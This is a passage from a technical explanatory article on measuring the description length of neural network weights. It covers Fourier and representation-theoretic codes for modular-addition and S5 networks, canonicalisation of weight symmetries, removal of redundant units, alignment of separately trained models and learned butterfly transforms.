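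For this model, then, what the Fourier description leaves out is mostly noise that makes the predictions slightly worse.

Four more training runs from different random starts led to three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run. When p is prime, the frequencies are interchangeable in the task, because multiplying every label by the same nonzero number preserves addition but can turn any frequency into any other. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove for a simplified network that each hidden unit comes to be dominated by the frequency that starts out largest and with its phases best aligned. Specifying which five of the 56 frequencies a network uses takes about 22 bits.

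Not every accurate network has sparse Fourier coefficients. Nanda and colleagues also trained models with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off random units during training. They measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The embeddings had Gini coefficients of 0.55 to 0.80 with weight decay, but 0.19 to 0.26 with dropout. Two of the dropout models had a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than any of the models with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout models need redundancy and had not trained for long enough.

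Models trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights never generalised. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty favours sparsity across individual units, which works against sparsity in the Fourier basis. If so, penalising description length in the wrong basis can keep a network from finding a solution that has a short description in another basis.

### A code for one weight vector

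Suppose 113 weights follow a single cosine. At 16 bits each, they take 1,808 bits. A Fourier code takes 38 bits: 6 to pick one of 56 frequencies, and 16 each for the amplitude and phase.

This leaves out two parts of the description length. One is the decoder, which must contain a formula such as A\*cos(2\*pi\*k\*x/113+t). As ordinary text, that is 21 characters or 168 bits, more than four times the length of the coded vector. But a network has hundreds of such vectors, and they can all share one decoder.

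An exact code must also include the residual errors, since trained weights aren't perfect cosines. Suppose the 16-bit values are evenly spaced and the errors are about a tenth as large as the weights. Each error then takes about 12.7 bits, 3.3 fewer than a weight. Sending all 113 errors brings the total to about 1,470 bits, which saves less than a fifth compared with sending the weights directly. Even if the errors are a thousandth as large as the weights, the total is about 720 bits. The 38-bit code is a fair measure only if the network still works without the errors, which has to be tested by running it with the simplified weights.

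He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU units at p = 23, whose two inputs share the same weights. Each unit has 23 incoming and 23 outgoing weights, which take 736 bits. Both sets closely follow cosines of the same frequency, and the outgoing phase is twice the incoming phase, as Gromov's condition requires when φ₁ = φ₂. The unit can therefore be coded as a frequency, one phase and two amplitudes. This takes 52 bits, including 4 to specify one of the 11 frequencies. Rescaling the ReLU unit can set one amplitude to 1, which leaves 36 bits.

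For all 512 units, this reduces the length from 376,832 bits to 18,432. Both codes waste 3,875 bits on the order of the units. That is 1% of the original length but 21% of the new one, so a symmetry can account for a much larger share of the description length when the code is more efficient.

Gromov's construction works with nearly any random phases if the network is wide enough, so a decoder could generate the phases from an agreed seed. The decoded network would then compute a different function from the original, with the same answers but slightly different scores.

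### A change of code, not a symmetry

The Fourier transform across labels is not a parameter symmetry. Let E be the transformer's 128 × 113 embedding matrix and F the 113 × 113 matrix of the transform. Given label a, the network looks up column a of E. If we stored EFᵀ instead of E, the network would look up the coefficients of some wave rather than the embedding of a, and give wrong answers. Later layers couldn't undo this, because they act on the 128 embedding coordinates, not across labels.

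A Fourier codec therefore has to undo the transform. The sender computes EFᵀ, which is sparse, and encodes it. The receiver decodes it and multiplies by F to recover E before running the network. The network runs with its original weights, apart from any errors the sender dropped.

By contrast, we can freely change the embedding coordinates in the network itself. Because this transformer has no normalisation, we can multiply E on the left by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix S, not only a rotation, if we make the usual compensating changes to the other matrices. The receiver can run the new weights directly without knowing S. S has 16,384 free parameters, equal to about 7% of the model's roughly 227,000 weights. For a rotation of the residual stream in Llama-2 7B, the corresponding figure is only about 0.1%.

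The two operations act on different sides of E, so they don't interfere. If S is a rotation, the lengths that Nanda and colleagues measured don't change. A general S can make a frequency stronger or weaker, but it can't remove a frequency or create a new one. The set of frequencies is therefore the same for every equivalent choice of embedding coordinates, while the number of zero entries in E depends on that choice.

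Using F and S together can shorten the code more than using either alone. With six frequencies, EFᵀ has twelve non-negligible columns, so the sender needs 1,536 numbers for the labels' embeddings instead of 14,464. If the twelve columns are linearly independent, we can choose S to map them to the first twelve coordinate vectors, which the decoder can fill in without receiving them. The sender then only has to list the frequencies to describe the embeddings. The other matrices absorb S, and at a fixed 16 bits per entry, their code stays the same length.

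### Rank and frequency in a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, trained one with a hidden state of width 256 and tanh units on the same task at p = 113. The trained network used the same six frequencies at every stage of the computation.

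Rangamani then used the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and counted how many pieces of each matrix the network needed to stay at 100% accuracy. For three of the four matrices it needed 12, one sine and one cosine for each of the six frequencies. For the matrix that updates the hidden state from its previous value, it needed 32. In other training runs, the number of frequencies varied between six and eight, and the rank of each of those three matrices was always twice that number.

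These low ranks are approximate. The 12 largest singular values of the embedding matrix make up 85.4% of the sum of all its singular values, so a lossless code would still have to describe the rest of the matrix.

The rank-one pieces didn't always match the waves. In the output matrix, they formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. In the other matrices they mixed frequencies, and the largest piece of the embedding matrix combined frequencies 47 and 29. This is probably partly because singular vectors have to be perpendicular on both sides of a matrix. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular across the labels, but the matching directions in the hidden state don't have to be. We can therefore learn from a low rank how many directions matter without learning that they are waves, which is one reason finding such a basis automatically is a separate problem.

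Removing any one frequency from the output matrix left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three together reduced it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to the chance level of 0.9%. This is consistent with the transformer results, in which every key frequency mattered, because Nanda and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy. A smaller margin raises the loss even when the correct answer still has the highest score.

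### The same waves in two algorithms

Two networks can store the same waves and still add in different ways. Researchers call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock algorithm. It multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circles but averages the two points. By the sum formulas, the average is

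cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

This point lies inside the circle, in a direction given by half the required angle. The hidden layer then doubles the angle. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the resulting score for answer c is

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The Clock's score doesn't have the first factor. In the Pizza algorithm, a frequency contributes almost nothing when a and b are nearly opposite each other on its circle, so other frequencies have to compensate. *The Clock and the Pizza* points out that this method needs only absolute values, rather than multiplication, and that ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

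*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how deep this difference goes. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, and that their units look almost identical after a suitable remapping. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. The 38-bit code for a weight vector works equally well for both kinds of network.

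### Bases for other groups

The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members, where one member changes nothing and every member has an inverse. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. The order of the rearrangements matters in S₅, so ordinary waves are not enough to form a Fourier basis for it.

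Representations take their place. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is irreducible if its matrices share no invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. For addition modulo an odd p, the irreducible representations with real entries are a constant and, for each frequency, a set of 2 × 2 rotations whose entries are sines and cosines. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A d × d matrix has d² entries, so together they supply 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 functions on the group, exactly enough for a basis.

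Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to compose elements within each of several groups. The embeddings of their main S₅ network had rank 17, out of a possible 120. The embeddings used only two representations, the one-dimensional sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, which account for 1 and 16 directions respectively. Networks trained from other random initializations often used different representations.

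Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. Replacing the scores with a combination of two such traces, one for each representation, reduced the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S₅ experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They explain the networks using subgroups of S₅, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave object 1 in place. This subgroup divides S₅ into five sets of 24, called cosets, according to where object 1 ends up. In their trained networks, nearly every hidden unit's response to each input was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. In a typical unit, the contributions of the two inputs cancel if and only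 if the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to one particular place. A nonzero output therefore rules out that place, and 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the one-dimensional sign representation. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The change should make the coset tests more reliable, because ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, but the matrix-multiplication account doesn't predict the improvement.

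Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that the two research teams had each seen part of the same structure. They found that a unit's weights for an input x have the form bᵀρ(x)a, where b comes from a small set of vectors that the representation ρ permutes among themselves. For the standard representation, the smallest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They prove that weights have this form if and only if they belong to a single representation and are constant on cosets.

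This makes it possible to compare codes for the 120 weights that connect one input to one hidden unit. The figures assume the standard representation and 16 bits per number, and again leave out residual errors and the decoder.

| Structure the code exploits | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 1,920 |
| a single representation | 16 | 259 |
| a single representation with a rank-one coefficient matrix | 7 | 115 |
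| constant values on five cosets | 5 | 88 |
| a single representation and cosets together | 4 | 70 |

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), also by He, Wang and colleagues, gives a reason to expect the rank-one structure. It proves that, for any finite group, an idealised form of training drives each unit to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), with coefficient matrices of rank one. The theorem assumes units that square their input and training on every possible pair, so it doesn't directly cover the ReLU networks in this dispute.

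The sets of permuted vectors also explain which representations networks tend to learn. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned one of them more often. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors has five members for that representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors, so it takes 25 units for the first representation and 100 for the second.

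To test the competing explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high bound in less time than checking every input. On 100 networks trained on S₅, checking every input took an average of 2.2 seconds per network. The program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues accept that this might be partly because they translated that explanation into a proof more loosely.

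In many of the networks where their own program failed, they found that the vector a varied between units that should have shared it, or some pairs of vectors were missing. But the weights of all 100 networks belonged to single representations and were concentrated on cosets, so each weight vector had a short code even in the networks whose algorithm they could not explain.

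## How can one representative be chosen for each network?

Converting the weights to a standard form before compressing them can stop the measured length from depending on where in an orbit training ended. A rule for doing this is called a canonicalisation. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, require the rule to send every member of an orbit to the same output, which must itself belong to the orbit. For a network, this means that equivalent weights become identical and the function doesn't change. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, because setting every weight to zero meets the first and leaving the weights unchanged meets the second.

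### A rule for each symmetry

One way to fix the order of the units in each layer is to sort them by some property and reorder the columns of the next weight matrix to match. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts by bias. This leaves ties if several units have the same bias, so a safer key is the list of a unit's incoming weights followed by its bias, compared entry by entry as in a dictionary. In a deep network, the sorting has to start at the input, because reordering one layer rearranges the incoming weights of the next.

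**Signs.** In a tanh layer, flip each unit so that its first nonzero incoming weight is positive.

**Scales.** In a ReLU layer, one can rescale each unit so that its outgoing weights have length 1. Another option is to balance the two sides. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, multiply a unit's incoming weights by

√(length of outgoing weights / length of incoming weights)

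and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, so that both lengths become equal. Balancing one layer disturbs its neighbours, so they cycle through the network repeatedly. They prove that the weights converge to a single setting, the one with the smallest sum of squares among all rescaled versions. Biases are rescaled along with the incoming weights but don't count towards the lengths.

**Invertible matrices.** Turning a block of an attention head's value matrix into the identity can save space, and it also gives a canonical form. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026) does the same in a different architecture and shows that the resulting form, [I | A], is unique. If an invertible matrix M relates two matrices of this form, then [I | A] = M[I | A′] = [M | MA′], so M = I and A = A′. The columns that become the identity must be linearly independent.

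**Rotations.** He and colleagues rotated a weight matrix W so that its Gram matrix WᵀW, the table of dot products between its columns, is diagonal. This gives a canonical form if we also put the largest diagonal entry first and flip axes so that every column has a positive sum.

Many language models don't need the rotation step. The learned scale factors in RMSNorm rule out most rotations unless someone first absorbs the factors into the neighbouring matrices. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if no two coordinates have the same scale factors in every normalisation step, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The scale factors move with their coordinates and keep their own signs when the coordinates' signs flip, so they would make a good sorting key. In five public models,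 Sweeney found up to 345 tied coordinates within a single normalisation step, but no pair that was tied in every step. Sorting by the first step's factors and breaking ties with those of later steps would give each of these models a unique order.

### A layer with three units

Suppose three ReLU units read a residual stream with two coordinates, just after an RMSNorm step without scale factors. They have no biases and feed a single output. We can reorder and rescale the units. We can also rotate the stream, as long as the matrices that write to it absorb the rotation. In the table, each unit's incoming weights are in brackets and its outgoing weight follows the arrow.

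| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 2) → −0.5 | (3, 4) → 0.6 | (−1, 2) → 1 |
| rescale so that outgoing weights are 1 or −1 | (2, 1) → −1 | (1.8, 2.4) → 1 | (−1, 2) → 1 |
| rotate so that the Gram matrix is diagonal | (2, −1) → −1 | (3, 0) → 1 | (1, 2) → 1 |
| sort by first incoming weight, largest first | (3, 0) → 1 | (2, −1) → −1 | (1, 2) → 1 |

After rescaling, the Gram matrix has rows (8.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 10.76). Its eigenvalues are 14 and 5, and the corresponding eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first unit's new coordinates are its dot products with these eigenvectors, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and −2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = −1. The two columns of new coordinates add up to 6 and 1, which are both positive, so neither axis needs flipping.

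Any other setting that these symmetries connect to the first one ends in the same last row. The order of the steps matters. Rescaling changes the Gram matrix, so it has to come before the rotation. The rotation changes the first incoming weights, so sorting has to come after it. Sorting can be left until then because neither the Gram matrix nor the column sums depend on the order of the units.

### Removing redundant units

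These rules cover symmetries that hold at every weight setting, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls universal. It calls equivalences that hold only at particular weights accidental. Duplicate units are a common source of accidental equivalences, because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. A pair with outgoing weights of 3 and 1 is therefore equivalent to the same pair with 2 and 2, but balancing and sorting give different results for the two. Balancing also fails when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, because the balancing factor is then zero. This is why Stock and colleagues' theorem requires every hidden unit to have both incoming and outgoing connections.

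The solution is to remove redundant units first. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a three-step procedure.

1. Remove units whose incoming weights are zero, and add their constant contributions to the output bias.
2. Merge units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or exact negatives, adding or subtracting their outgoing weights.
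3. Remove any merged unit whose outgoing weight is now zero.

The network 3 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(−x − 1) + 2 tanh(0.5) + tanh(2x) has four hidden units. The third is constant and adds 0.92 to the output bias. The first two merge into a unit with outgoing weight 3 − 3 = 0, so both can be removed, although each one alone affects the output. Only tanh(2x) and the bias remain. Farrugia-Roberts proves that this procedure always leaves the fewest units that can compute the function. For h units, it takes time proportional to h log h, about as long as sorting them.

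Farrugia-Roberts gets a canonical form within the original architecture by setting the weights of redundant units to zero instead of deleting the units, then fixing signs and sorting units by incoming weight and bias. This rule provably meets both requirements for a canonicalisation. Ties in the sort are harmless, because any two nonzero units with the same incoming weight and bias would already have been merged. An earlier rule by Rüger and Ossen (1997) flips units to make their biases positive, then sorts them by bias. It has no step for handling redundant units, so it gives different results for two networks that differ only in the incoming weights of an idle unit.

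Zero, constant and proportional units are redundant in a feed-forward layer with any nonlinearity, so much of this carries over to other architectures. But Farrugia-Roberts points out that larger networks have further kinds of redundancy that nobody has catalogued. ReLU layers already have some. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the four units in

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

compute x₁ + x₂. The two units in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) do the same. None of the four original units is idle or constant, and no two are proportional, so the three steps would leave them all in place.

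Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicate units, but they may contain near-duplicates. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the proximate rank of a network as the smallest number of hidden units that suffice after changing each weight by at most ε. Deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can decide this in every case unless P = NP. A greedy method gives an upper bound. It goes through the units in order, adding each one to an existing group if it lies within ε of the group's first member and starting a new group otherwise. Suppose three units have equal biases and incoming weights of 5, 6 and 7, and ε is 1. In that order, the method forms two groups, because 7 is too far from 5. If the unit with weight 6 comes first, all three form one group. The bound depends on the order of the units, so anyone who reports it should sort the units first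 or try several orders.

The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and Farrugia-Roberts expects that many real networks could be easier. It is an open question how often trained networks lie close to networks with redundant units. In an encouraging result that Farrugia-Roberts cites, Casper and colleagues (2021) found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove them with little effect on performance.

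### Small changes and large jumps

Suppose two units have incoming weights (1.01, −5) and (1.00, 5), and the rule sorts units by their first weight, largest first. If training raises the 1.00 to 1.02, the units swap places. Two entries in the canonical matrix then change by 10, although no weight changed by more than 0.02.

A cleverer sorting rule can't prevent such jumps. Suppose two units have incoming weights u and −u, where u is a vector in the plane, and both vectors turn slowly through 180 degrees. If the canonical form starts with u first and never jumps, it must keep the same unit first throughout, so it ends with −u first. But the turn has only swapped the two vectors, so the canonical form should still have u first, which is a contradiction. Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous canonicalisation exists for reordering two or more points in two or more dimensions, though ordinary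 sorting is continuous when each point is a single number. They prove a similar result for rotations of d-dimensional space when d is at least 2 and there are at least d points.

For rotations, the jumps occur near repeated eigenvalues. Consider the Gram matrices

- with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1), whose eigenvectors lie along the original axes;
- with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1), whose eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees to them.

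The matrices are almost equal, but the rule rotates one network by 45 degrees relative to the other. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every rotation in the plane of their eigenvectors keeps the Gram matrix diagonal, so the rule doesn't pick a unique representative. This always happens when two or more eigenvalues are zero. He and colleagues suggest handling rank-deficient matrices by computing the Gram matrix from several weight matrices that share the rotation, though the matrices in their models had full rank.

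The identity-block form has a similar weakness, since nearly equal matrices can have very different forms. In the simplest case, with one row and two columns, it turns (0.01, 1) into (1, 100) and (−0.01, 1) into (1, −100).

The effect of a jump on the description length depends on the codec. If the codec encodes every weight independently in the same way, a jump in rotation can change the length, but a swap of two units can't. Jumps also make it hard to compare checkpoints from one training run weight by weight, because a tiny update can look like a large one.

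### Aligning with a reference network

We can also pick a reference network and reorder the units of every other network to resemble it, instead of using a sorting rule. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) do this in *Git Re-Basin* to average the weights of separately trained networks. They score the similarity of each pair of units, one from each network, and then solve a linear assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Suppose unit 1 scores 10 and 9 with the two reference units, and unit 2 scores 9 and 1. Matching the highest-scoring pair first leaves unit 2 with a score of 1, for a total of 11, while the other pairing gives 9 + 9 = 18. Standard algorithms find the best pairing efficiently, without trying all n! pairings of n units.

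The scores can come from the units' activations on a shared data set, which makes each layer a separate problem. They can also come from the weights, which requires no data, but then the layers interact because reordering one layer rearranges the weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best set of orders is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices. Their practical method finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until no order changes. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

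Alignment to a fixed reference would be a proper canonicalisation if the method always found the best pairing and there were no ties. All reorderings of a network would then end at the same setting, the one closest to the reference. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses Git Re-Basin this way, as a "canonicalization step" before it trains a model to generate weights. However, the layer-by-layer method can get stuck at different solutions depending on the units' initial order, so two equivalent networks may end at different settings.

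Even a perfect solution would depend on the reference. Reordering the reference's units reorders every aligned network in the same way, so "unit 17" means only the unit that matches the reference's unit 17. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids favouring one trained network by aligning a set of them to their average, which it recomputes as the alignment improves. This is less arbitrary, but the order of the units is still a choice, because reordering all the networks together leaves every distance to the average unchanged. If a codec stores only a network's differences from a reference, the total description length must also include the reference, unless the receiver already has it.

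Aligning two transformers takes a rotation as well as reordering. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) first find the rotation O of the residual stream that brings one model's matrix R_B closest to the other's R_A. The exact solution is O = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A. They then pair up attention heads and feed-forward units by solving assignment problems. To compare heads, they use the query–key and value–output products, which they call canonical representations of each head. These products are useful for comparison but take more space to store than their factors. At a width of 4,096 and 128 coordinates per head, a full product has 16.8 million entries, 16 times as many as its two factors combined.

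Bringing the weights close together doesn't guarantee that the networks match in any useful sense. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested alignment by moving in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measuring how far the loss rose above the average of the two models' losses. These are the results for pairs of Pythia models, where lower is better.

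| Alignment | 160M weights | 410M weights | 1B weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| closest weights | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| trained, one model moves | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| trained, both models move | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Choosing the closest weights hardly helped the smallest pair and made the other two worse. Training the rotations and other continuous changes to reduce the loss along the line worked far better. Applying these changes to both models improved the results again, even though Li and Shen prove that this adds no freedom, since one model could absorb both sets of changes. The search that changed only one model had therefore missed better alignments.

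Sweeney shows that matching can fail when the list of symmetries is incomplete. In models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Sweeney shuffled the residual coordinates and flipped the signs of about half of them. Matching by correlation recovered just under 50% of the shuffle, because a flipped coordinate correlates strongly and negatively with its true partner, so the method avoids pairing them. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation recovered the whole shuffle.

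In that experiment the two models computed the same function, so a correct match existed. When the functions differ, the match can depend on whether the models are matched directly or through intermediate models. Sweeney compared fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights after 1,500 training steps, in a set-up that recorded the true correspondence. Matching the final models directly recovered 60.3% of the coordinates, matching them through the base model recovered 11.4%, and combining matches between successive checkpoints recovered 91.1%. A true canonical form would make all three methods agree. For models from separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no match of the full set of coordinates remained valid on new data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable matches.

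### When the canonical form is long

A canonical form gives every member of an orbit the same length, but not necessarily the shortest one. In the toy network from the first section, the active ReLU unit has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weight 1. Balancing changes them to about 0.84, −0.84 and 1.19. The codec has codewords only for −1, 0 and 1, so it can't store the balanced network. Rescaling to make the outgoing weight 1 instead would leave the unit unchanged.

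Diagonalising a Gram matrix can similarly make weights harder to compress. For example, it can turn a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) into one with rows (0.85, 0.53) and (1.38, −0.32), which has no zeros or repeated values. Sorting can also make compression worse when a codec stores weights in blocks, because it can break up repeated patterns.

Removing redundant units usually shortens the code, as it did for the toy network. But with the same codec, a network that computes 2 ReLU(x) needs two identical units with outgoing weight 1, because merging them would require a weight that the codec doesn't have, such as 2.

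One could instead define the canonical form as the member of the orbit with the shortest code, and use a fixed rule to break ties. This meets both requirements, but it requires searching the orbit, which Koike-Akino's method does only in part. The chosen weights would also depend on the codec, and the search would never find the Fourier code for modular addition, because that code doesn't rely on a symmetry.

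## How can a basis be found before compression?

Basis search means looking for coordinates in which given weights have a short code. For example, a sender can use the Fourier code for modular addition only if they know to try sines and cosines. Unless the change of coordinates is a symmetry, the receiver has to undo it, so the sender also has to describe the basis, which takes bits.

### The cost of a basis

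Suppose the sender writes a weight matrix as W = TC + E, where T is the basis, C holds the coefficients, and E is the error left after rounding or dropping some coefficients. The total length is

L(T) + L(C | T) + L(E | T, C),

where the bar means "given". A lossy codec leaves out the last term, as the 38-bit Fourier code does.

The first term can be as large as the matrix itself. A 64 × 64 matrix takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per weight. The table gives the number of bits needed to specify some bases for this matrix.

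| Basis | What the sender transmits | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| one of 16 agreed transforms | its number in the list | 4 |
| a random rotation | a seed for the random-number generator | 32 |
| a learned butterfly transform (described below) | 256 numbers and 18 yes-or-no choices | 4,114 |
| any rotation | 2,016 numbers | 32,256 |
| any invertible matrix | 4,096 numbers | 65,536 |

Encoding an arbitrary rotation therefore takes about 8 bits for every weight in one square matrix of the same width. If the rotation shortens the code by 1 bit per weight, about eight matrices must share it for the savings to offset the bits used to encode it.

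Sometimes the receiver can work out the basis without being sent it. The principal components of a layer's inputs depend only on the earlier layers and the text that passes through them. A receiver that has decoded those layers can run an agreed text through them and compute the same components, provided the sender and receiver round in the same way. This doesn't work for a basis that also depends on later layers.

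### Zeros that any matrix can have

QR decomposition writes any square matrix as W = QR, where Q is a rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) and R is zero below its diagonal. For a 64 × 64 matrix, we first rotate so that the first column lies along the first axis, which makes its other 63 entries zero. We then rotate the remaining 63 axes so that the second column lies in the plane of the first two axes, which gives 62 more zeros. Continuing in this way gives 63 + 62 + … + 1 = 2,016 zeros.

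Almost half of R's entries are zero, and the method produces as many zeros from random noise as from trained weights. But Q has 2,016 free parameters and R has 2,080 entries on or above the diagonal, which add up to 4,096, the number of entries in W. The zeros therefore don't shorten the description if the sender has to transmit Q.

The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, produces even more zeros, because Σ is diagonal and 4,032 of its entries are zero. But U and V have 2,016 free numbers each, so with the 64 singular values the total is again 4,096. The sender saves space only if some singular values are zero or small enough to drop. Keeping only the 8 largest, for example, leaves 960 free numbers. The resulting matrix is as close to W in squared error as any rank-8 matrix can be, so singular vectors are the right basis for a codec that exploits low rank.

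The count changes if the rotation is a symmetry. Suppose W writes to a transformer's residual stream. The sender can rotate the whole stream so that W becomes R, adjust the other matrices to compensate, and leave out Q. The receiver fills in the zeros of R without being told where they are, then runs the rotated network. This saves 2,016 numbers, or 32,256 bits.

These are the same bits that bits-back coding could recover from the rotation, so the sender can't save them twice. The same rotation must be applied to the other matrices that use the stream, and they will usually have no zeros. A network with random weights would give the same saving, so the saving comes from the architecture and doesn't measure what the network has learned.

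Inside a ReLU layer, the rotation has to be stored. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* avoids this by changing the nonlinearity. It splits each hidden vector into two parts and multiplies each part by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the two parts. Rotations within either part then pass through the nonlinearity, and the next weight matrix can absorb them. In an image classifier with this nonlinearity, rotating before pruning raised the share of parameters that could safely be removed without retraining from roughly 30% to 70%. However, the classifier was 4.52% less accurate than a ReLU version even before pruning, so the method avoids storing the rotation but loses some accuracy.

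### Transforms agreed in advance

If the sender and receiver have already agreed on a transform, specifying it takes almost no bits. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images use, writes a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. If neighbouring numbers are similar, a few low-frequency waves are enough to approximate the list.

Koutnik, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2010) used this kind of code in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space* to look for networks with short descriptions. They searched over frequency coefficients instead of weights, and an inverse transform turned each set of coefficients into full weight matrices. They tested the networks on balancing a pole, throwing a ball, and a maze task that requires long-term memory. Fairly short bit strings could describe some of the solutions.

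Other papers changed the search method or the transform. *Evolving neural networks in compressed weight space* (2010) combined frequency codes with an evolutionary algorithm, and *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) applied cosine codes to recurrent networks that predict text one character at a time. Changing one cosine coefficient changes weights all over the matrix. *A wavelet based encoding for neuroevolution* instead uses wavelets, which are waves confined to a small region, so each coefficient affects only the weights in that region. In an octopus-arm control task, evolution with wavelets produced better solutions in fewer generations.

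In all this work, the search was limited to networks that already had short codes. The results are good evidence that such networks can solve some tasks, but ordinary training may produce weights that a cosine transform doesn't compress at all.

A cosine code may compress weights poorly because it depends on their order. For the four weights 3, 1, −1 and −3, one cosine coefficient contains 99.5% of the energy. If we reorder them as 3, −3, 1 and −1, the largest coefficient contains only 68%. Unlike pixels, hidden units have no natural order, so a sender could reorder them to make the weights smoother.

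The Fourier code for modular addition works because the labels are in their natural order. If the 113 labels were scrambled, the sender would also have to transmit their order. This would take up to log₂ 113!, or about 612 bits, which is still small compared with the savings.

### Learned fast transforms

Some families of transforms are more flexible than a fixed transform but have fewer adjustable numbers than an arbitrary rotation. The fast Fourier transform suggests one such family. To transform N numbers, it separates the even-numbered entries from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in pairs. Splitting each half repeatedly in the same way gives log₂ N stages, and the matrix for each stage has only two nonzero entries per row.

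In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) kept this pattern of zeros but used an optimiser to find the nonzero entries. The product of the stages, called a butterfly matrix, has only about 4N adjustable numbers because blocks within a stage share their entries. The optimiser also determines whether each stage separates the even and odd entries, whether it reverses the first half, and whether it reverses the second half. These three yes-or-no choices at each of the six stages for N = 64 make up the 18 in the table.

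In their first experiment, Dao and colleagues gave the optimiser the complete matrix of a known transform and had it search for a matching butterfly matrix. It recovered the Fourier, cosine, sine, Hadamard and Hartley transforms at every size up to 1,024, with a typical error per entry below 0.0001. It also recovered convolutions up to size 512. It only approximated the Legendre transform, which doesn't fit the butterfly pattern exactly.

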